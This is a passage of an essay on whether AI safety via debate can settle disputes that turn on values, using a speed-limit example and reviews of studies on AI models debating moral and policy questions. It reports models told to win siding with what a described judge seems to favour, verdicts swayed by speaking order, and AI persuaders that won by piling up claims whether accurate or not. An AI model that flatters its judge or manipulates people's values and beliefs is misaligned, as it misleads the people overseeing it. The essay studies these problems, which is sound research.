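Hobbhahn wrote *The limits of AI safety via debate* in about five hours for a course on AI safety. He thought debate worked well when the judge and the debaters understood the world in broadly similar ways and were similarly intelligent. To show what happens otherwise, he imagined someone travelling back to 1800 and trying to convince a stranger that "Today I played Fortnite", an online video game, while an equally well-informed opponent denied it. The stranger has never heard of computers or the internet and can't check that either exists.

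Hobbhahn listed several more conditions. The judge must be able to understand the ideas and check the parts of the argument in a reasonable time. The judge also needs good intentions and must not favour one side for personal or political reasons. The truth has to be easier to explain than a simple falsehood, and the debaters must not be deceptive.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to most of this list in the comments. He pointed out that the stranger doesn't have to understand electricity. The full case for the game's existence might be a tree with 2<sup>1000</sup> branches, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the debate follows only one path through it. That path might end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly, which a person in 1800 could test. The branches only have to end in claims that the judge already knows or can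 easily check.

Hobbhahn also worried that the honest debater would have to prove both that such a game is possible and that he played it, while the opponent would have to defeat only one of these claims. Shah replied that the opponent must choose the weaker claim to attack and can't go back to the other. If the weaker claim survives, the judge has a reason to trust both. Shah accepted that a judge needs some minimum of general ability, and agreed that debate would not work with a dog as the judge.

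These replies persuaded Hobbhahn that most of his criticisms were wrong or much weaker than he had thought. He had assumed that a debater would need to explain the true theory to expose a false one, but he came to think that finding holes in the false theory would be enough to begin with. The two agreed that debate depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Hobbhahn never included shared values among his conditions. He came closest when he suggested that a company's leaders might have different ideals from its safety team and so choose different winners. Shah answered that if the leaders wanted their AI systems to deceive them and destroy humanity, the company needed better leaders. If they merely tolerated some exaggeration, he didn't see why he should care. Shah saw debate as a way to make an AI system do what you want, which is in the interests of whoever designs it.

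This is a reasonable answer for a company that knows what it wants, but it doesn't help the two residents who want different speed limits on the same road, because a system that does what one of them wants will disappoint the other.

Shah's reply about the balloons also works less well for values. Suppose the debate in 1800 is about whether slavery is wrong. If the judge defends slavery because of false beliefs about enslaved people, a debater can attack those beliefs one at a time. But if the judge accepts every fact about how enslaved people suffer and says that their suffering doesn't count, the debater has to find a moral judgement the judge already makes that leads to the opposite conclusion. There may be one, but if there isn't, an experiment with balloons can't supply it.

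### The argument

We can set out the case against debate as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards debaters for convincing the judge.
2. When the question is what to do, the verdict depends on what the judge believes and on what the judge values.
3. Two judges can agree on every relevant fact and still weigh the outcomes differently.
4. If their verdicts then differ, no further fact will bring them together.
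5. Therefore, on such a question, the verdict depends on the values of whoever happens to be judging.

The speed limit shows how this could happen. The extra minute per trip adds up to about 121,700 hours a year. If the limit prevented ten injuries, that is about 12,170 hours of extra driving for each injury prevented. If it prevented only five, it is about 24,330 hours.

Suppose one judge would accept up to 20,000 hours of extra driving to prevent an injury, and another would accept up to 5,000.

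| | The limit prevented ten injuries | The limit prevented five injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Extra driving per injury prevented | 12,170 hours | 24,330 hours |
| Judge who accepts up to 20,000 hours | Keep the limit | Drop the limit |
| Judge who accepts up to 5,000 hours | Drop the limit | Drop the limit |

A debate about causes can decide the matter for the first judge. Suppose she begins with a 20% chance that the limit prevented ten injuries and an 80% chance that it prevented five. She expects it to have prevented six, at about 20,280 hours per injury prevented, so she narrowly rejects it. The last section's finding about similar roads would raise the chance of ten injuries from 20% to 60%. She would then expect the limit to have prevented eight, at about 15,210 hours each, and would change her verdict.

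The same debate can't change the second judge's decision. Even if he became certain that the limit prevented all ten injuries, it would still take more than twice as many hours as he accepts. The debate also can't change the decision of a judge who accepts 30,000 hours, since that judge would keep the limit either way.

The first premise makes this worse. Proving to the second judge that the limit prevented ten injuries does not help the debater who wants to keep it. To win, this debater must persuade the judge to give up more to prevent injuries. If developers trained debaters on many judges like him, they would reward skill at changing people's values, whether or not they intended to.

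### Do the premises hold?

The first premise just describes the game. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to apply and because the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

Developers can build systems that argue without trying to win. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype called CONSIDER, in which an AI system argues from values opposed to the user's. The system is instructed to help users clarify their own values rather than defeat them. The first premise doesn't apply to CONSIDER because it has no contest or verdict, but this also means that it doesn't use the method that Irving and colleagues proposed.

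The second premise holds for questions about what to do, but a judge's values need not affect the answer to every question in a debate. Someone who cared nothing about injuries could still work out how many the limit prevented. By Rudner's argument, values can affect even this verdict, because the judge may demand more evidence for one answer than for the other. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict reduces this problem.

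The fourth premise is true almost by definition. If two judges agree on every relevant fact, there are no more to find. But real judges don't have all the relevant facts. Our two judges might agree about what caused the drop in injuries and both be wrong about the delay. Suppose a debater shows that each trip takes only 20 seconds longer, not a minute. The extra driving time falls to about 40,600 hours a year, or 4,060 for each of the ten injuries, and both judges now want to keep the limit.

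So judges with different values reach different verdicts only when the time lost falls between the amounts they accept. Below 5,000 hours both would keep the limit, and above 20,000 both would drop it. A debate that seems stuck on values may therefore be stuck only because the debaters are arguing about the wrong fact. A mild winter would not have changed the second judge's mind about the limit, but learning that the delay was less than about 25 seconds would have.

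### How often are values the cause of a dispute?

The third premise is only that two judges can agree on the facts and still weigh outcomes differently. That would matter little if it were rare, and Stevenson declined to say how often it happens.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the sources of people's disagreements about the risks of AI. They used language models to break down the arguments made by guests, many of them scientists or technologists, in 493 long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. They then compared optimists with pessimists on the same topic, including people who had never spoken to each other, and used the models to look for pairs of premises that could not both be true or acceptable. They called a disagreement a root if it would survive even after the two people settled their other disagreements.

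| Topic | Present facts | Causes | Forecasts | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could destroy humanity | 19.0% | 40.1% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| AI and jobs | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.8% | 6.7% |
| AI and human relationships | 6.9% | 42.3% | 10.7% | 33.4% |

The figures are shares of root disagreements, except the 33.4% for values in the last row, which is a share of all disagreements on that topic. The table leaves out disagreements over definitions.

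Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A debate could at least address these questions, though neither man can look up the answers yet.

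Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversations with AI can make people less lonely. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not dispute her measurements. He valued human company for itself and doubted that comfort from a machine could replace it, so another study showing that people felt less lonely would not answer his objection.

Many disputes are about both facts and values. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about how much social disruption is acceptable for a change that benefits people on average. If they settled the first two questions, they would still disagree about the last, though perhaps over a smaller range of policies.

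These results are a good reason to look for disputed beliefs before concluding that a dispute is about values, but they are weaker evidence about how often values divide people in general. Guests on a technology podcast may prefer to argue about technology. They also left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method does recover unstated values, and that an earlier project found the same pattern when it brought opposing experts together for months. The excess of value disagreements about relationships could also be due to chance, because only 65 of the conclusions on that topic were clearly optimistic or pessimistic.

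Discussing causes also doesn't always end a disagreement about them. According to Koçak and colleagues, the experts in that earlier project moved only slightly closer together after months of structured discussion. And the arguments people gave in the study may not be the reasons they hold their views. Someone who loses the argument about jobs might have had another objection all along, like the resident who said that even ten prevented injuries would not have been enough.

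### Can argument change what a judge values?

The argument that differing values defeat debate does not cover arguments that supply no new facts. The economist Lionel Robbins believed that "there is no room for argument" about values. Putnam contrasts him with another economist, Amartya Sen, who for many years defended the possibility of reasoned argument about ethics.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen called a value judgement basic if the person making it would hold it whatever the facts turned out to be. If someone says that a rise in national income is always an improvement, we can ask whether they would still think so if the poor had become poorer. If they say no, the judgement was not basic, and facts bear on it. Sen thought we could sometimes show that a judgement was not basic but could never prove that one was, because there is always another case to ask about.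 The judge who accepts only 5,000 hours per injury may therefore not know whether he would stick to that figure until someone tests it.

Debaters can also test whether a judge's values are consistent. Suppose this judge supports a school crossing that delays drivers by a total of 15,000 hours for every injury it prevents. If he thinks all injuries are equally bad, he can't justify accepting 15,000 hours of delay per injury there but no more than 5,000 on the main road.

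The political philosopher John Rawls described this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). We start with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we revise whichever we are less willing to keep, and continue until our principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

The judge could make his views consistent in several ways. He could raise the number of hours he accepts for the main road to 15,000, and would then keep the limit if it prevented ten injuries. He could stop supporting the crossing. Or he could decide that injuries to children are worse than injuries to adults, and keep supporting the crossing while opposing the limit. He can't choose between these positions on consistency alone, because all of them are consistent. The judge who accepts 20,000 hours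 can consistently support both the crossing and the limit, and she has no reason to move towards his view.

The version of reflective equilibrium in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is more demanding, because it also removes errors caused by ignorance, bias and lack of time. Irving and Askell still expect some disagreement to remain. They repeat the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing the judge's errors may not reveal one fixed set of values, and the result might depend on which errors a debater points out first.

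Perhaps the judges share some deeper value that would settle the matter. Suppose both decide that the time people lose from their lives is what really matters. Their disagreement about values then becomes a question about how long injuries last. If a typical injury takes a year of normal life from its victim, or about 8,800 hours, both judges should drop the limit, because it adds 12,170 hours of driving for each injury it prevents. That includes the judge who began by accepting 20,000 hours.

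But this works only if an hour in traffic is as bad as an hour of pain. Most people would say it isn't, and the judges may disagree about how many hours in traffic are as bad as one hour of pain. They would then share a deeper value but still disagree about how to apply it, much as before.

Some psychologists think political disagreements often have this form. Irving and Askell cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that people with different political views put different weights on the same fundamental moral considerations. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) lists these as care, fairness, authority, loyalty and sanctity. On this view, people may care about all five and still disagree, so shared values may not be enough for debaters to settle a dispute. The same paper describes value pluralism, the view that such disagreements can reflect legitimate differences in moral outlook rather than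 anyone's mistake. If that is right, debaters could not settle such a disagreement by correcting a judge, because no judge would have made a mistake.

### Correction and manipulation

If argument can change what judges value, debate may settle some disputes that facts can't. But we would need a way to tell whether a debater had corrected a judge's values or manipulated them.

Suppose the debater who wants to keep the limit tells the second judge that nobody will notice an extra minute. The opponent replies that the city is taking nearly 14 years of people's time every year. Both statements fairly describe 121,700 hours. If hearing about the minute leads the judge to raise the number of hours he would trade to 15,000, he may have corrected an oversight about how little each driver loses. Or the debater may have exploited a tendency to ignore small harms when they fall on many people. In both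 cases, the judge heard the same words and changed his mind in the same way.

Liu and colleagues could measure manipulation because their detective story had a real culprit, which gave them a correct answer to compare judgments with. There is no such answer to check when a judge puts a price on an injury. A moral realist might say there is a correct price, but would still need an independent way to find it before using it to check the debaters.

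In 2018, Irving and colleagues were unsure whether argument could correct mistaken moral sentiments. They proposed testing this by choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then measuring whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

Irving and Askell later proposed a test based on an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent about 5,000 résumés in answer to real job advertisements and randomly gave the applicants names that sounded white or African American. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical résumés. In the proposed test, debaters would argue about whether to call an applicant back. An argument that relied on the applicant's name might sound so obviously racist that some judges would stop discriminating.

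The test is useful because researchers don't need to know whom the employer should hire, only to agree that the applicant's name shouldn't matter. Because it depends on that agreement, the test can't be extended to every moral dispute. Most people already accept that a name is irrelevant, so a judge who stops relying on it is following a principle the judge probably held before. We have no such principle for deciding whether the small size of each driver's delay is irrelevant, because that is part of what the two judges disagree about.

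Debate might strengthen a bias even when everyone agrees what the bias is. Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. Judges who are willing to change when someone reveals a bias could become less biased. But if judges enjoy hearing their prejudices confirmed, both debaters may do best by confirming them. Irving and Askell's intuition is that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, but they don't know which side people are on.

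Researchers could look for warning signs by asking judges for their opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues suggest. If the second judge's answer keeps switching until the end of the debate, rising to 15,000 hours when one debater speaks and falling back to 5,000 when the other does, the debate has not shown what he values. But a steady answer might only mean that one debater was better at manipulating him.

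They could also give the same debaters the opposite sides. If a debater can raise one judge's figure from 5,000 hours to 15,000 and lower a similar judge's figure from 15,000 to 5,000, we learn little about the road from either change. A contributor to *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, tentatively predicted something similar for very capable debaters with human judges, which is that their arguments on complex questions would depend mostly on something other than what is true. That is a guess about future systems, but if it is right about complex factual questions, value questions are unlikely to be safer.

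One could also tell the judge afterwards how the debater chose the wording. The debater might have tried hundreds of ways to describe the delay and chosen "an extra minute" because it swayed the most people. Some judges would feel cheated and go back to their old price. Others would say that the phrase had helped them see the matter clearly. Their approval is some evidence that the phrase corrected them, but a thorough manipulation would also change what they approve of.

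The opponent has a reason to expose manipulation, and Irving and colleagues recommend keeping statements short, so that a debater would need many of them to manipulate the judge and the opponent would have time to object. This helps more against a hidden trick than against an open argument that a minute's delay is small. When the argument is open, the judge already knows what the debater is doing and has to decide whether the smallness of the delay is a good reason. The opponent can only describe the same delay differently, and the judge then has to decide whether that description gives a good reason.

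Agreement between the debaters wouldn't answer the question either. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models that agreed on a moral verdict cited more similar values than models that disagreed. The models may have reached shared values for good reasons, or one may have followed the other.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as a bias. Hobbhahn worried that judges would vote for whatever benefits them financially or helps their party. A judge who drives on the road every day should ignore the inconvenience when deciding how many injuries the limit prevented, but he should consider it when deciding whether the city should keep the limit, because the inconvenience is one of the things at stake. He should still give his own inconvenience no more weight than anyone else's. Even this depends on an idea of fairness that debaters might have to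 defend.

### How much of the argument survives?

Differing values defeat debate in fewer disputes than it first seems. The judges must weigh the outcomes differently, and the facts must be such that those weights lead to different verdicts. The judges must also still disagree after finding any inconsistencies in their views and any deeper values they share. Debate can't settle such a dispute without changing what one of them cares about, and we have no reliable way to tell whether that change is an improvement.

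Debate can therefore sometimes lead people with different values to agree. If one judge accepts up to 5,000 hours per injury and another accepts up to 20,000, they will agree about any limit that requires fewer than 5,000 or more than 20,000. People with different values also don't always need a method other than debate, since most of the disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found over jobs and human extinction were about causes or forecasts.

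The argument is also a weak objection to using debate to advise one person about their own life, because that person wants the verdict to depend on their values. They may still worry that a debater has manipulated those values.

But when a decision binds many people, the choice of judges matters as much as the quality of the debate. Suppose developers recruit a hundred judges to train a system that advises cities. Sixty accept up to 20,000 hours per injury prevented, and forty accept up to 5,000. The debaters prove to all of them that the limit prevented ten injuries, and the side that wants to keep it wins 60% of the verdicts. Training favours that answer, so the finished system recommends keeping the limit. If the developers had reversed the proportions of judges, the same debates would have produced a system that recommends dropping it. Both systems would be right about the injuries, but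 the developers would have decided how much an injury is worth when they recruited the judges.

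## What happens when AI systems argue about moral and political questions?

In the example of the hundred judges, we knew how many hours of driving each judge would accept to prevent an injury. Researchers who run debates on real moral and political questions don't know this about their judges and have no answer key. They can still record whether a debate changed a verdict, whether the debaters came to agree, and whether the result depended on who spoke first.

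In some experiments, AI models discuss a question until they agree, without a judge. In others, the debaters address a separate judge, as Irving and colleagues proposed. Only experiments with a separate judge test anything like AI debate. Discussions without one are still useful because they show how models respond to moral arguments. This matters because developers often use models as judges.

### Models that argue until they agree

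For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen selected the 1,000 posts that had most divided readers of a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Two models read each post and decided whether the poster, the other person, both or neither was at fault, or whether more information was needed. If the models disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to make the correct verdict their top priority and not to change their verdicts merely to reach agreement.

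| Models | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | How often each changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 50% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first about 464 posts and later agreed about 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times, so in at least 284 of those 290 cases, Gemini switched to GPT-4.1's original verdict. Their frequent agreement therefore doesn't show that they found the most reasonable answer together.

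GPT-4.1 may have had better arguments, but it was also much more lenient. Before any discussion, it judged the poster not at fault in about 80% of cases or more, while Gemini did so in about half. If Gemini had been the one that rarely changed its verdict, the two models would presumably have agreed that many more posters were at fault.

GPT-4.1 was less stubborn when Sachdeva and van Nuenen had the models answer in turn, so that the second could read the first one's verdict before giving its own. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 immediately agreed with it nearly 90% of the time, but Claude immediately agreed only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 went first. The two had agreed 66% of the time when neither could see the other's answer, so going second seems to have made GPT-4.1 more likely to agree and Claude less likely.

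A statistical model of all these discussions separates how much an AI model repeats itself from how much it follows others. GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a verdict were about eight times higher if it had given that verdict in the previous round, and about nine times higher if another model had just given it in the same round. GPT-4.1 therefore looked stubborn or compliant depending on whether it had already committed to a verdict or another model had spoken first.

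The order of speakers affected the verdicts as well as the speed of agreement. When all three models took part, they cleared the poster more than 70% of the time if GPT-4.1 went first and Claude went last. This tilt towards leniency disappeared when Claude went second.

The posts were the same in every order, so the reasons alone did not determine these verdicts. The verdicts still have some value, because the posts had divided human readers, and when the reasons on each side are about equally strong, something else has to decide the verdict. Order might matter much less in easier cases. But a person whom the models blamed could fairly complain if the models would have cleared them in a different order.

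### Did the models come to share values?

Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy and empathy. To compare two explanations, Sachdeva and van Nuenen divided the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across both. Explanations from models that gave the same verdict scored between 0.4 and 0.5, so two explanations with five values each would share about three.

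When two models began by disagreeing and ended by agreeing, the similarity of their values rose by 30–60%, compared with only 6–17% when they never agreed.

The labels were not very precise. When a person labelled some of the same explanations, the similarity between their labels and the model's was only 0.53. So when two models agreed on a verdict, the values they cited were nearly as similar as two readers' labels for a single explanation.

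This still doesn't show that the models agreed because they had come to share values. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited values that GPT-4.1 had already cited, such as personal autonomy. But they had to explain their new verdicts somehow, and they had just read GPT-4.1's explanation. They could have switched for a bad reason and then repeated GPT-4.1's values to justify the switch.

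When models were instructed to prioritize convincing their opponent, they changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often. Debaters in AI debate have the same incentive, so we should not expect them to settle a moral question between themselves.

### Moral debates with a separate judge

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used a separate judge. The researchers started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. One asked whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a pupil who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. The researchers asked four models each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' prior beliefs, but accepted that this was a fairly weak measure.

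Before a debate in which the speakers took turns, a model read a description of the judge and chose which side to defend. The researchers had written the description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above punishing a wrongdoer might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice.

The models abandoned their own answers much more often when they had a description of the judge (p < 0.0001). They were instructed to win, and they often chose the side the judge seemed likely to favour.

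This is a problem for the original design, in which debaters also choose their own answers. If a debater adopts a judge's mistaken factual belief, the opponent can try to expose the mistake. But if the judge cares more about retribution than the opponent does, there may be no mistake to expose, so the debater can safely flatter the judge.

However, the real judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had instructions to be objective and did not play the judge in the description. The experiment therefore shows how models choose sides, but not whether flattering a vindictive judge would work.

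Speaking order mattered here too. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker can answer everything the opponent says and gives the last speech, which goes unanswered. Developers can remove this advantage by having both sides write their speeches at the same time and showing them to the judge in both orders.

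### Was the judge open to persuasion?

In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question after hearing different pairs of models argue both sides. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer. A judge who tossed a coin each time would have averaged about 58%.

Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. The judge may instead have recognised that one side of each question had a stronger case. Measuring the judge's beliefs before the debates would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers measured only the debaters' beliefs.

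This makes their main finding hard to interpret. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs than against them. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But AI models learn from similar text and often have similar opinions. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, a debater who argued sincerely was usually defending a view the judge already held. Sincere debaters would then win more often even if the models were good at lying.

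The researchers also asked another model, GPT-5, to compare arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though they were less persuasive in the debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that debaters may write more elaborate arguments when they don't believe them, as human liars sometimes do, but the researchers don't know whether this comparison holds for AI.

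These questions have no known answers, so we can't check whether the judge was right to resist the arguments that GPT-5 rated more highly. The judge may have rejected some weak but polished arguments, or ignored good arguments that it disagreed with.

The debaters' skill also affected the verdicts. OpenAI's o3 won 80% of its simultaneous debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% of those with Claude Sonnet 4, even though each model argued both sides of every question. Khan and colleagues found that skilled debaters made judges more accurate about stories, because skill helped the honest side more. Nobody can measure judges' accuracy on moral dilemmas in the same way. If o3 can win from either side, its wins are weak evidence of which side is right.

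### When a model debates itself

Differences in skill matter less if the debaters are copies of one model. In *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025), two copies argued for opposite views on a statement, in two speeches each. A third, neutral copy acted as the judge and rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after the debate. Most of the statements came from the Political Compass, a questionnaire about economic and social views. As a check, the researchers added some nonsense statements, such as "It is much healthier to draw circles rather than triangles."

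They also ran debates in which the copy defending the model's original opinion had instructions to argue badly. It hesitated, spoke vaguely and contradicted itself, while its opponent argued as well as before. The table shows how far some models' opinions shifted on average.

| Model | After rewording the question | After a fair debate | After a debate with one weakened side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
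| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 70B | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 7B | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large moved more than twice as far from its original opinion when that opinion had a poor advocate. The opinion was no less reasonable than before, and the neutral copy had the same training as the copies arguing. A better judge might have produced the missing arguments without help.

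Rennard and colleagues treat a small shift as a sign that a model's bias is deeply entrenched and a large one as a sign of flexibility. But a model might also keep its opinion because the opinion is right. Llama 7B moved almost nine points on a 20-point scale after either kind of debate, which looks more like a weakness than open-mindedness. The averages also leave out the direction of each change, so they can't show whether debate brought models with different opinions closer together.

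*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) reports debates between copies of a model that were given opposed political views. Each copy repeatedly rated its attitude from 0 to 10 during the debate. The study also tested the model without an assigned view. When the model leaned to one side, the copy playing the other side gave up much of its position. When it had no clear leaning, both copies moved towards the middle.

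In these debates, the copies playing political opponents drifted towards the model's own opinion even when no neutral copy took part. They may have found common ground by slipping out of character rather than by responding to good arguments. Rahman and colleagues found that giving an AI judge a person's profile did not make its verdicts match that person's more closely. We should therefore be wary of using AI models as substitutes for human judges with opposed values.

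### How AI debaters appeal to values

People can at least assess what AI debaters say about values. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 60 human debates from Chinese competitions with AI debates on the same topics. They used an AI system to label which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values each argument appealed to. These values include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence.

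The human debates drew on an average of 4.9 of the ten values, while the AI debates drew on 5.4 to 5.6. The difference was clearer within single speeches, where AI debaters appealed to a wider range of values. In a debate about whether love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers kept returning to human dignity and care for others. An AI debater also appealed to pleasure, personal growth, social stability and free choice.

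The researchers then asked 120 judges from university debate teams to rate debates without knowing who had produced them. GPT-5.4 scored 6.01 out of 7 for expressing values clearly, compared with 5.77 for people. But people scored higher for staying focused on a few values, with 5.91 compared with 5.47 for GPT-5.4. When judges chose the more focused of a human debate and an AI debate, they picked the human one 74% of the time.

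An unfocused debate could make a value disagreement harder to find. If a debater in our city brings up tradition, achievement and personal freedom as well as delays and injuries, the judge may miss the one comparison the verdict depends on.

AI debaters may also bring values into disputes that don't need them. On motions about facts, the AI systems averaged between 5.1 and 5.9 values, compared with about 4.5 for people. On motions about values, people and AI systems drew on about the same number. Li and colleagues warn that appealing to more values is not necessarily worse, since it might reflect a wider range of perspectives. Their judges rated how well the debates expressed values, not which side was right, so we don't know whether the extra appeals changed anyone's mind.

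### Changing people's minds about policy

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes of mind in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each person rated their support for a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader that was either an AI model or a human, and then rated their support again. People were not told which kind of persuader they had.

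In the first experiment, the human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn cash prizes. They raised support by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they narrowed the gap but were still less persuasive than the AI.

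The AI models seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers slowed the models down and limited their messages to about the length of the debaters', the advantage disappeared. The average number of checkable claims in an AI conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12.

Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims they made predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of the persuader's claims were false. If these people had been judges, they would have rewarded persuaders for adding claims, true or false.

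Each person heard from only one persuader, so this was much closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent would have had a reason to expose false claims, but with only a few short turns it could not answer 37 of them and might have to leave most unanswered. That is a good reason to limit speech length, as Kenton and colleagues did when their critic began to win by writing more and more.

Among people who opposed a policy before these conversations, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. People's opinions about policy can therefore change, even when they start on opposite sides.

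But their values may not have changed. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people by providing information. Someone who comes to believe that a policy will cost less, or save more lives, can support it without changing how much they care about money or lives. Since inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, some people may have moved further from the opinion they would have held knowing the facts.

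In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people about the policies again. Among those who replied, the effect of talking to an AI model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader was no longer detectable. People may have forgotten the arguments or heard good replies to them. Either way, a judge's opinion just after a debate may be a poor guide to what the judge will think later. This matters for a hospital board, whose members may have to defend their decision long after they have forgotten the debate.

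The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with an AI model or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The larger donations show that people's behaviour changed, but not whether they had been giving too little before.

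### Judges with opposed values

None of these experiments recruited people for their opposed values and asked them to judge the same debate on a value question. Rennard and colleagues came close in one respect by asking 20 people from varied cultural backgrounds for their opinions on 16 questions before and after reading AI debates. But they wanted to compare people with AI models and did not select people who disagreed about values. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with opposed beliefs, but both their experiment and the later one by Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers.

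Researchers could run the missing experiment using the dispute about the speed limit. They could recruit people who would accept 5,000 hours of extra driving to prevent an injury and others who would accept 20,000. Everyone would first agree on what the limit had done, then read the same debate about whether to keep it. Half would read it with the order of the speakers reversed. Before the debate, straight after it and several months later, the researchers would ask each person how many hours they would accept.

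If both groups moved towards whichever side spoke last, we would have learned more about persuasion than about the speed limit. If they moved closer together regardless of who spoke last, and stayed there, debate would have reduced a disagreement about values. The researchers would still not know whether the number of hours people settled on was right.

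## What can debate still do when a dispute turns on values?

The city in our example has to choose a speed limit even if its residents never agree on how much driving time to give up to prevent an injury. No debater can say which resident is right without taking a side. Debate can still help if the city changes the question, the judge or the kind of answer it will accept.

### Answering with a condition

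The simplest change is to take the disputed value out of the question. The city asks how much extra driving it takes to prevent one injury, instead of whether to keep the limit. Suppose the debate leads the judge to expect that the limit prevents eight injuries a year and adds about 15,200 hours of driving for each one. The city can then publish a conditional answer, which is that the limit is worth keeping if you would accept more than 15,200 extra hours of driving to prevent an injury, and not otherwise.

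A judge who would accept 5,000 hours and a judge who would accept 20,000 can both agree with that sentence, although they will act on it differently. The debaters also have less reason to appeal to the judge's feelings about injuries or traffic, because those feelings shouldn't affect the figure. They still might, since a judge who wants the limit gone may be too quick to believe that it prevents few injuries. The city would therefore do well to find a judge who never uses the road.

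The trouble with conditional answers is that we can't always separate the facts from the values, as Putnam argued about words like "cruel". Even here, someone decided that injuries and driving time were the only things worth counting. Suppose slower traffic also makes the year quieter for 300 households. Let *a* be the number of hours of driving that a resident would accept to prevent one injury, and *b* the number they would accept to give one household a quieter year. The resident should want to keep the limit if

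8*a* + 300*b* > 121,700.

Someone who would accept 5,000 hours per injury should now keep the limit if they would also accept more than about 272 hours for each quieter household. For someone who would accept 10,000 hours per injury, that threshold is only about 139 hours.

Most residents could manage two numbers. But a plan for every road in the city might also affect pollution, bus times, shops and children's freedom to walk to school, and a resident would need a number for each. Using the conditional answer might be harder than answering the original question.

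Debaters could also argue about what goes into the formula, since leaving out quiet makes the limit look worse to anyone who values quiet. The city can partly avoid this problem by including every item that any resident requests. A resident who doesn't care about quiet can set *b* to zero. But the city still has to measure each item, and people who disagree about how much children's freedom matters may also disagree about what counts as children's freedom.

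### Judging by a stated standard

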